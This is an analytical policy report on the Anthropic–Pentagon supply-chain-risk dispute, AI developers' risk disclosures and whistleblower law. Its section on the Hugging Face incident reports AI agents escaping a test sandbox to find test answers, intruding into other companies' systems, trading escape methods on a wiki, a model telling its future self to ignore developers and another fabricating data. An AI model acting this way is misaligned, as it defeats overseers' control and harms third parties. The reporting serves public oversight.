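The government's case is stronger than the insults in the February posts suggest. An army that builds a model into its operations needs to know that the model will do what commanders ask. Anthropic says openly that it trains Claude to follow a set of values, and a buyer cannot identify those values by examining the finished model or predict every refusal. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

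A supplier can cause trouble here without being malicious. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier creates a risk whenever it can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology. It also argued that officials accountable to the president and the public should make decisions about war. Judges have little expertise to correct the Pentagon on such a point, and in April they were asked to do so during a military conflict.

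A supplier's public statements can also be legitimate evidence of how it will behave. If a chief executive announces that some military uses of a model are unacceptable, a careful buyer will wonder whether the next version will refuse them. Michael could have mentioned the press for that reason rather than to retaliate. And if criticising the customer were enough to turn a failed negotiation into a constitutional case, any contractor could protect itself by criticising the customer publicly before refusing its terms.

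Lin answered some of this. Anthropic can't change a deployed model or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could in theory do the same, so only its criticism set Anthropic apart.

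Her answer addresses the fear of sabotage better than the fear of refusal, because a model that has learned to decline a task will do so without the company doing anything. Testing should reveal many such refusals, but it may miss one that matters in an unfamiliar emergency. However, the best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

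The legal scholar Michael Dorf raises the more basic question of whether refusing contract terms is speech at all. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) suggests that it usually isn't. In that case, law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the ban on openly gay service members. The Supreme Court held that this was conduct, which outsiders would understand as a protest only if the schools explained it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's explanation of its refusal was protected, but the refusal itself may not have been. Lin could avoid this problem because she found that officials were punishing the explanation. If the D.C. Circuit is right that they were punishing the refusal, Dorf's question becomes decisive, and a developer that turns down a military use has little constitutional protection.

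Both courts reasoned from the timing of the penalty, but they linked it to different events. Lin observed that Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years without a penalty, and was penalised only after it criticised the Pentagon in the press. Katsas observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without a penalty, and was penalised only after it refused the clause. Both observations are correct, because within a few months the Pentagon made a new demand that conflicted with limits it had previously accepted, Anthropic refused, and the dispute became news.

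The February 24 meeting gives some support to the D.C. Circuit's explanation. Hegseth threatened the designation and the wider ban there, two days before Amodei published his refusal. According to Heck, he would carry out the threat if Anthropic rejected the clause. She did not describe any demand that the company stop talking to the press. This evidence is not conclusive, because newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks and Hegseth may already have been angry about the coverage.

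Lin thought accepting the clause would not have saved Anthropic. She inferred this from a government filing, which said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. But that filing came months later and is hard to reconcile with an ultimatum that offered Anthropic a way out.

The ideal comparison would be a developer that refused the same clause quietly, but Axios reports that the other model-makers accepted the Pentagon's standard. Most likely, the government would not have acted if Anthropic had signed, and the public criticism gave officials a further reason to act and made them keener to do it publicly. The First Amendment claim depends on whether they would have gone as far against a developer that refused quietly, and the evidence doesn't settle that.

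Whether government power discourages other developers from speaking depends on what they want to say. The Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's general advocacy for AI safety for two years, and even the majority that ruled against Anthropic called such advocacy protected. Amodei told staff in a leaked message that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly for supporting AI regulation, but neither court found that this had caused the penalties. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that lobbies for a new law while on good terms with its government customers.

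A developer that publishes evidence of its model failing at a military task can take much less reassurance from the rulings. If it also restricts that use, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could allow officials to punish the restriction without having to answer for discouraging the publication of such evidence. The company would also struggle to know in advance which court's explanation was closer to the truth.

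### Where the cases stand

The two rulings can operate side by side because they cover different orders. The D.C. Circuit left in place the designation under § 4713. The Pentagon had reaffirmed that designation on June 3, and Anthropic then challenged it in a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Lin ruled against the § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. The practical result is close to what MeriTalk described in April. The Pentagon excludes Anthropic, and defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere. Other agencies may buy Claude, but Lin's ruling does not require them to.

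On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements described different threats. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The full court could rehear the case without deciding whether there was retaliation, since a majority that shared Henderson's view of the statute could strike down the designation on that ground alone.

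In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit upholds Lin's reasoning and the D.C. Circuit keeps its own, the Supreme Court may have to decide how much a contractor must prove when officials punish it for a refusal that it also defended in public.

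## What AI developers published and argued for while depending on governments

American AI developers kept publishing alarming findings after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models could find unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked another company. Both companies endorsed the option of slowing AI development. xAI and Meta published much less, but they had also published little before February 2026. The public record therefore shows no broad chilling effect. There could still be a narrower effect on findings about military use, but outsiders would have trouble seeing it because developers give agencies a lot of risk information in private.

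### What each developer reported about dangerous capabilities

Developers report most dangerous-capability findings in system cards, documents that describe how a new model behaved in tests. The table below lists the cards for major 2025 models alongside two outside ratings. The transparency scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates how much 13 companies disclose about their models. The technology site Aigazine lists most of these scores. The grades and comments come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for AI regulation.

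| Developer | Dangerous-capability results for a major 2025 model | Transparency score, 2025 (out of 100) | Reviewers on its testing, mid-2026 | Overall safety grade, end of 2025, then mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: same day, in detail | 46 | Strong on deception and on AI that does AI research | C+, C+ |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about three weeks after its experimental release, briefly at first | 41 | Less detailed than Anthropic or OpenAI | C, C |
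| OpenAI | GPT-5: same day, in detail | 35 | Widest range of risks | C+, C |
| Meta | Llama 4: same day, conclusions without scores | 31 | More tests than before, but none on manipulation | D, D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4: six weeks later | 14 | "Gaping holes", including no results on AI research | D, F |

AI developers' transparency scores did not rise or fall with their government business. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon awards with the same $200 million ceiling, but their scores ranged from 14 to 46. Meta had no such award and scored lower than three of the four.

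The timing also doesn't fit the idea that defense awards discouraged disclosure. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card on July 9, 2025, five days before the Pentagon announced the awards. Meta and OpenAI had become less transparent even earlier. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Llama 4 and o3 as the models behind their 2025 scores. Both models came out that April, before the awards. The index also covers subjects such as training data and energy use, so it is only a rough guide to openness about risks.

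The 2026 safety grades can't show much about the designation's effect. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, three months after the designation and nine days before the export letter to Anthropic. Two of the models it assessed, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1, came out before the designation. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may be trivial, since its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had also added an indicator on military use, so a company could lose marks without publishing less.

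xAI is the one company whose record looks like a chilling effect. Its grade fell to an F in the period when it joined SpaceX, a large government contractor, and agreed to supply models for classified networks. But the reviewers' main complaint was that xAI ran too few tests and showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A company that doesn't look for dangers has few findings to suppress. Fear of officials could in principle explain the missing tests, but xAI was already testing little before it had a Pentagon contract to lose.

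Anthropic's behaviour after the designation is more informative. In April, while suing the government, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make this announcement, because it also advertised how capable the model was. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic had less to gain from that admission.

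### Laws that now require some of this disclosure

California law now requires large AI developers to publish some safety information. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, eight weeks before Hegseth announced the designation. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

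New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and regulators gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that commits them to sending safety reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. The office keeps most of what it receives confidential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

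These laws can hide a chilling effect. Suppose that a company would freely publish ten findings a year and the law requires eight of them. If fear of officials cut the number it would freely publish to four, it would still have to publish eight. Outsiders would see a drop of two, although the number the company would freely publish had dropped by six. Since California's law covers all the leading American developers, none of them can serve as a comparison group.

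The laws may also make companies promise less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. A company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer such wording even without threats from officials.

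A researcher looking for a chilling effect should therefore focus on disclosures that no law requires. OpenAI made several in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose model had done it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own hacking tests on July 20 and announced this the next day. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and searched for the answers to the tests.

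OpenAI's July 21 statement was preliminary (OpenAI, 2026). Within three days, other AI executives were demanding more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. It published a full technical report on August 26, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released an independent report on the models' behaviour the same day.

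OpenAI's technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was unflattering to the company. It says staff had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what those signs meant, and the tests resumed.

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, where they swapped answers and ways of escaping their test environments. People using OpenAI's office network had apparently visited the wiki on June 21, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research topic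 for system cards and papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

| Episode | Earliest known sign inside OpenAI | First public report | OpenAI's public acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Late May (related behaviour), July 19 (security alert) | July 16, by Hugging Face | July 21 |
| Posts on the German wiki | June 21 (visits from its network) | September 4, by outside researchers | September 5 |
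| Six further incidents | Unclear; the earliest happened in October 2025 | Mostly OpenAI's own | September 16 |

OpenAI released the six further incidents along with the disclosure framework it had promised. In one, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, then made up a company's earnings when it couldn't get the data. In another, a model left notes telling its future self to ignore developers' instructions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases have no fixed deadline, and legal or security obligations can delay any case. OpenAI decides which category a case belongs in, so it has a lot of control over the deadline.

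In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 had taken part in a real attack, one day after connecting the model to it. OpenAI had strong reasons to fear the government. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline a month earlier over a much smaller problem, and OpenAI was already limiting access to GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Its quick disclosure counts against the idea that government power strongly discourages developers from disclosing risks.

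But silence would have been risky, because Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and might have identified OpenAI by itself. The sequence fits a prediction drawn from Jung and Kwon's model that a company will start talking about a problem once outsiders discover it. That prediction holds whatever the company's reason for staying quiet, and the wiki episode could have embarrassed OpenAI with customers as easily as with officials. No published account of either episode describes officials asking OpenAI to keep quiet.

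The six further incidents are better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to disclose, because nobody outside the company had forced it to disclose most of them. OpenAI may also have wanted to influence future rules. Its alignment researcher Kai Chen told Axios he hoped the disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations".

### What developers tell governments in private

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major models before and after release. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also sent Anthropic the export letter, so a developer that reports a frightening result to CAISI is reporting it to the department that can take its model off the market.

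The arrangement can fix problems quickly. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI corrected them within one business day and later disclosed them. The public has learned most of CAISI's results on American models from the developers. CAISI has been more willing to publish its own criticisms of Chinese models, starting with a long report on DeepSeek in September 2025. The British institute publishes some results on named American models, and OpenAI cited one of the institute's cyber evaluations of GPT-5.6 in the July statement on Hugging Face.

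Government leverage increased private disclosure in the summer of 2026. To get the export controls lifted, Anthropic promised the government access to frontier models before release, quick reports of any method for getting around a model's safeguards, and computing power for joint research, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", but set no criteria for that decision. None of the promises Spencer Fane describes concerns what Anthropic tells the public.

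The classified cyber assessments under Executive Order 14409 are even harder for outsiders to follow. According to a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), developers themselves cannot examine the benchmarks or check whether officials apply them consistently. The memo proposes that independent federally funded research centres run the tests, though their reports would also be classified.

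The Pentagon's 2025 contracts also require companies to share information about risk. The Intercept sued for more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help officials anticipate dangers from near-future models. The stated purpose was to "avoid strategic surprise". The companies also promised briefings on how their models perform and where the technology is heading.

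A company could still publish what it had told the Pentagon, unless the exercise was classified or a redacted clause forbids it. But the forecasts regularly give officials warnings that the public doesn't get. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. Khlaaf said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. On this view, publishing the forecasts would help only if somebody independent checked them.

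Findings about military performance would embarrass the Pentagon most, and almost none are public. System cards describe commercial models. Anthropic also built Claude Gov, a version for classified networks with its own safeguards (thezvi, 2026, *A Tale of Three Contracts*). No comparable public report shows how often Claude Gov makes mistakes. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 contract amendment. Secrecy rules alone could explain these gaps, but they would also hide any chilling effect.

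### Arguing for and against regulation

The leading developers had mostly taken their positions on regulation before the Pentagon awards. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

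OpenAI then moved closer to the new administration's position. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have been deferring to a president who opposed regulation, or he may have changed his mind because Chinese models had become much stronger, which was the reason he emphasised.

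Anthropic kept supporting regulation and drew criticism from officials. It opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025, and endorsed SB 53 that September. In October, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei responded with a statement that stressed how often Anthropic agreed with the administration, mentioned the company's Pentagon contract, and defended its support for SB 53. The accusation may have softened his tone, as Penney's theory of conformity would predict, but it did not change the company's position.

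Political spending followed the same pattern. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes state-by-state regulation, raised more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed $65 million to its own political groups. On February 12, 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The timing suggests that Anthropic was not trying to placate the administration.

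After the designation, Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked message to staff in which he had criticised the administration, but Anthropic maintained its position on regulation. He later called for "pacing the frontier", which included placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating safety standards between developers and governments. Anthropic also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

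OpenAI's statements are stronger evidence because it had kept its Pentagon business and had more to lose. In 2026 it called for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary. In August, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks quoted by the blog thezvi. Chen said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". OpenAI thus became more outspoken about risk as officials gained power over its releases, whereas a chilling effect would have made it less outspoken.

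Some of these statements committed the companies to little, since a company can call for a global agreement that may never happen and still oppose a state bill that might pass. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would support a pause only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Its reviewers also found that reassuring statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

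A company commits to more by signing the EU's code than by giving a speech. All four companies that won Pentagon awards accepted at least the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had no such award, rejected the code in July 2025, saying it went too far. Dependence on the Pentagon evidently did not keep developers from accepting rules on severe risks.

### Competition, security and liability

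Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment at the height of the Pentagon dispute. The company had promised to stop developing any model it could not make safe enough. On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, it published a new policy under which it would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* described the change as part of a race in which several companies were loosening their safeguards.

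Competition explains Anthropic's new policy better than pressure from Hegseth does, even though the dates look suspicious. The policy was a long technical document that Anthropic could hardly have written in response to a meeting held the same day. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, three months before the Pentagon awards, when it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a risky model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind also weakened its commitment to pause, as did Meta, which had no Pentagon award. And two days after the meeting, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which it would have done if it had wanted to appease Hegseth.

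The change also concerned how Anthropic would act on a danger, and the same policy promised more disclosure through regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. The weakened pledge therefore does not measure whether the company was discouraged from disclosing risks.

Security is a legitimate reason for some delays. OpenAI's models had exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and publishing the details before those companies could fix them would have helped attackers. Security does not explain why OpenAI failed to mention the wiki, because a short announcement would have revealed little.

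Liability and investors could explain more. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and a candid report about a model's failures could become evidence. According to press reports summarised in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. A share sale can give a company a financial reason to withhold bad news, but securities law punishes companies that hide serious risks from investors.

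Antitrust law can also keep companies from consulting each other. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed the law barred it from comparing contract terms with Anthropic during the Pentagon negotiations. Two developers could each quietly accept the same clause, and outsiders might mistake their silence for fear.

### What Chinese developers publish

If state power discouraged developers from disclosing risks, Chinese companies should disclose the least. Their government approves chatbots before public launch, controls what the models may output and can punish a company with little interference from courts. Chinese developers do publish very little about severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba each an F for risk assessment. None of the three has published a safety framework, although Z.ai signed an international pledge in 2024 to write one.

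Some Chinese AI developers are about as transparent overall as some American ones. DeepSeek scored 32 on the 2025 transparency index and Alibaba 26, compared with 31 for Meta and 14 for xAI. The gap is widest on catastrophic risk, where Chinese developers usually publish no results, while American developers such as Anthropic publish detailed ones.

Chinese law helps to explain this. The rules on generative AI require a company to remove illegal content, retrain the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities, not the public. They were not written with biological weapons or runaway AI in mind. A national framework encourages companies to share information about AI risks, but it isn't binding. The institute's reviewers criticised Chinese companies for leaving catastrophic risk to government guidance, which one called "complete passivity". A company that waits for instructions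 may publish nothing because nobody has told it to, rather than out of fear.

Chinese institutions have sometimes discussed severe risks openly. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. Alibaba disclosed that one of its agents had acted without permission during training, and the reviewers thought it handled the incident properly. Chinese institutions can evidently discuss these subjects, though they might be forbidden to publish a finding that embarrassed the Communist Party.

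The comparison with Mistral, the leading French developer, also weakens the case that state power is responsible. Mistral has signed the EU's code and operates under a government with far less control over speech than China's, but it too received an F for risk assessment and has no published safety framework. It got a D- for sharing information, the same grade as DeepSeek and lower than Alibaba and Z.ai. The Chinese developers' and Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, so there may be fewer dangerous abilities to report, and the companies may have less money to spend on finding them.

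Chinese companies also release many of their models for anyone to download, which lets outsiders run the tests that the developers did not publish. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous capability for long, whether or not the developer fears its government. It does not make a company transparent in other ways, as Stanford HAI notes of both DeepSeek and Meta.

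## Legal protection for AI employees who report danger

AI employees can reveal dangers that their companies have decided not to disclose. American law protects some who warn a manager or a government official, but hardly any who warn the press. European law protects some public warnings, though not leaks of classified information. Employees have the least protection on secret military work, where telling a journalist about a danger can be a crime.

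### Why older laws leave gaps

The United States has no general whistleblower law. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), private-sector employees rely on separate statutes for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception. No federal law forbids a company to train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so an engineer who discovers that a model can do this may have no violation to report. Employees of federal contractors have broader protection, which covers reports of some dangers that break no law.

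The engineer may not know how serious the danger is, either. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in three out of 100 attempts. Whether that leads to a disaster depends on who gets access to the model, how well its safeguards work and what attackers can already do without it. If the law protects only people who can show that harm is likely and imminent, the engineer has to wait to report the danger with protection, which leaves less time to prevent the harm.

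### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk. The law offered him little help, but press reports exposing the agreements led OpenAI to say it would not take back anyone's vested shares and to release most former employees from the promise.

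In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who criticise the company over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

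OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns. Other companies have responded in very different ways. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels*, a review of seven developers by a nonprofit called the AI Whistleblower Initiative, found wide differences in what staff could report, how well the company protected them and whether anyone independent reviewed their reports. One AI company sent the nonprofit a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for better channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

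*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry more transparent. Governor Newsom had requested the report around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and California enacted SB 53 three months after the report came out. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley argued that severance and nondisclosure agreements "create a chilling effect" on AI staff. The pressure he described came from employers rather than the government.

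### California, Europe and the bill in Congress

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the problem through work, including contractors and former staff | AI employees (the defence-bill version adds contractors) |
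| What they can report | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of the EU's AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law |
| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The employer or a public authority, and sometimes the public | Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor |
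| Main remedies | Court order against retaliation, legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

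An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge deciding whether to block the punishment during the lawsuit must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees". Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

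The legislature narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that answered opponents' concerns, including the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections and an exemption for "lawful activity of the federal government". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for weakening the safeguards. The title goes too far, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, such as misleading the public about catastrophic risk. An engineer who doesn't work on safety has no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger, but the older law protects them if they report a violation, without requiring them to show that 50 people might be hurt.

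In Europe, legal protection for people who report violations of the AI Act began on August 2, 2026. The EU directive protects only reports of violations, but neglecting a danger can itself be a violation, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. They add that it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models a company uses only internally. The directive would not normally protect an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract.

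The directive also protects people who go public after reporting a problem if nobody has acted adequately, usually within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would retaliate or are colluding with the company. A developer's employee who feared pressure from officials might therefore have a lawful reason to go to the press, though EU countries have applied this part of the directive differently.

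The American bill would fill more of the gap at home, but it has moved slowly. Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Business groups were still lobbying over the defence bill on October 6, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). By early December there was no sign that Congress had enacted the protections in either form.

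Congress could also weaken California's law. A bipartisan House draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### How dangerous, and how certain?

SB 53 and the federal bill, like the contractor laws, require both "substantial and specific danger," which describes how serious the danger must be, and "reasonable belief," which describes how sure the employee must be that it exists.

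Judges have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" in cases about federal employees, including one brought by Teresa Chambers. The government dismissed Chambers as chief of the US Park Police after she told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages had made parks and roads less safe. In 2010 the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers eventually got her job back. Unlike with staff shortages, nobody has years of records on what happens after a model learns to attack power stations, so an AI engineer could easily show that the harm would be serious but struggle to show that it was likely.

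Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned, before the Hugging Face intrusion, that a model might escape its test environment and break into another company. SB 53 would protect the employee only if they had reason to fear mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, or had evidence that OpenAI had broken the law's other rules. The federal bill would require only a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, which the employee could establish more easily. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current laws would protect such a warning to a government body.

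### What AI staff say, and what they do

Evidence on how AI staff see these protections is mostly anecdotal. In interviews reported in *Call on AI Companies*, many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. The policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* reports that anonymous surveys show fear of retaliation, though worried staff may be more likely to respond.

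The nonprofit AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what might stop them from speaking up and which channels they would use. It also includes questions that only insiders could easily answer, to exclude impostors without recording names. The survey could provide the first useful figures, but they may be biased because AIWI campaigns for whistleblower protection and staff choose whether to take part. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, too large for comparing individual companies.

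Some employees go to journalists despite the lack of protection. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through the press. One case concerned the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove restrictions on its model. Laws that protect only reports made through official channels therefore appear to leave out a route that AI staff use.

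No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower provisions is publicly known. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the reason was sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason, SB 53 might not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot would seldom meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

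### A dangerous finding in a secret military model

An engineer with a security clearance might test a model her company built for the Pentagon, find that it can break into the control systems of civilian power stations, and want the public to know.

The engineer's options depend first on whether her finding is classified. The government can classify information that a contractor produces for it. Under Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, an engineer who thinks a new finding may need to be classified must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. The agency is also the developer's customer, so the customer decides whether she may tell the public. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If she thinks they have done so, she can formally challenge the decision, but she still can't publish the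 finding on her own judgment.

| Who she tells | If the finding is classified | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A manager cleared for the project | Lawful, and contractor law protects her if the manager is responsible for handling misconduct | Same protection |
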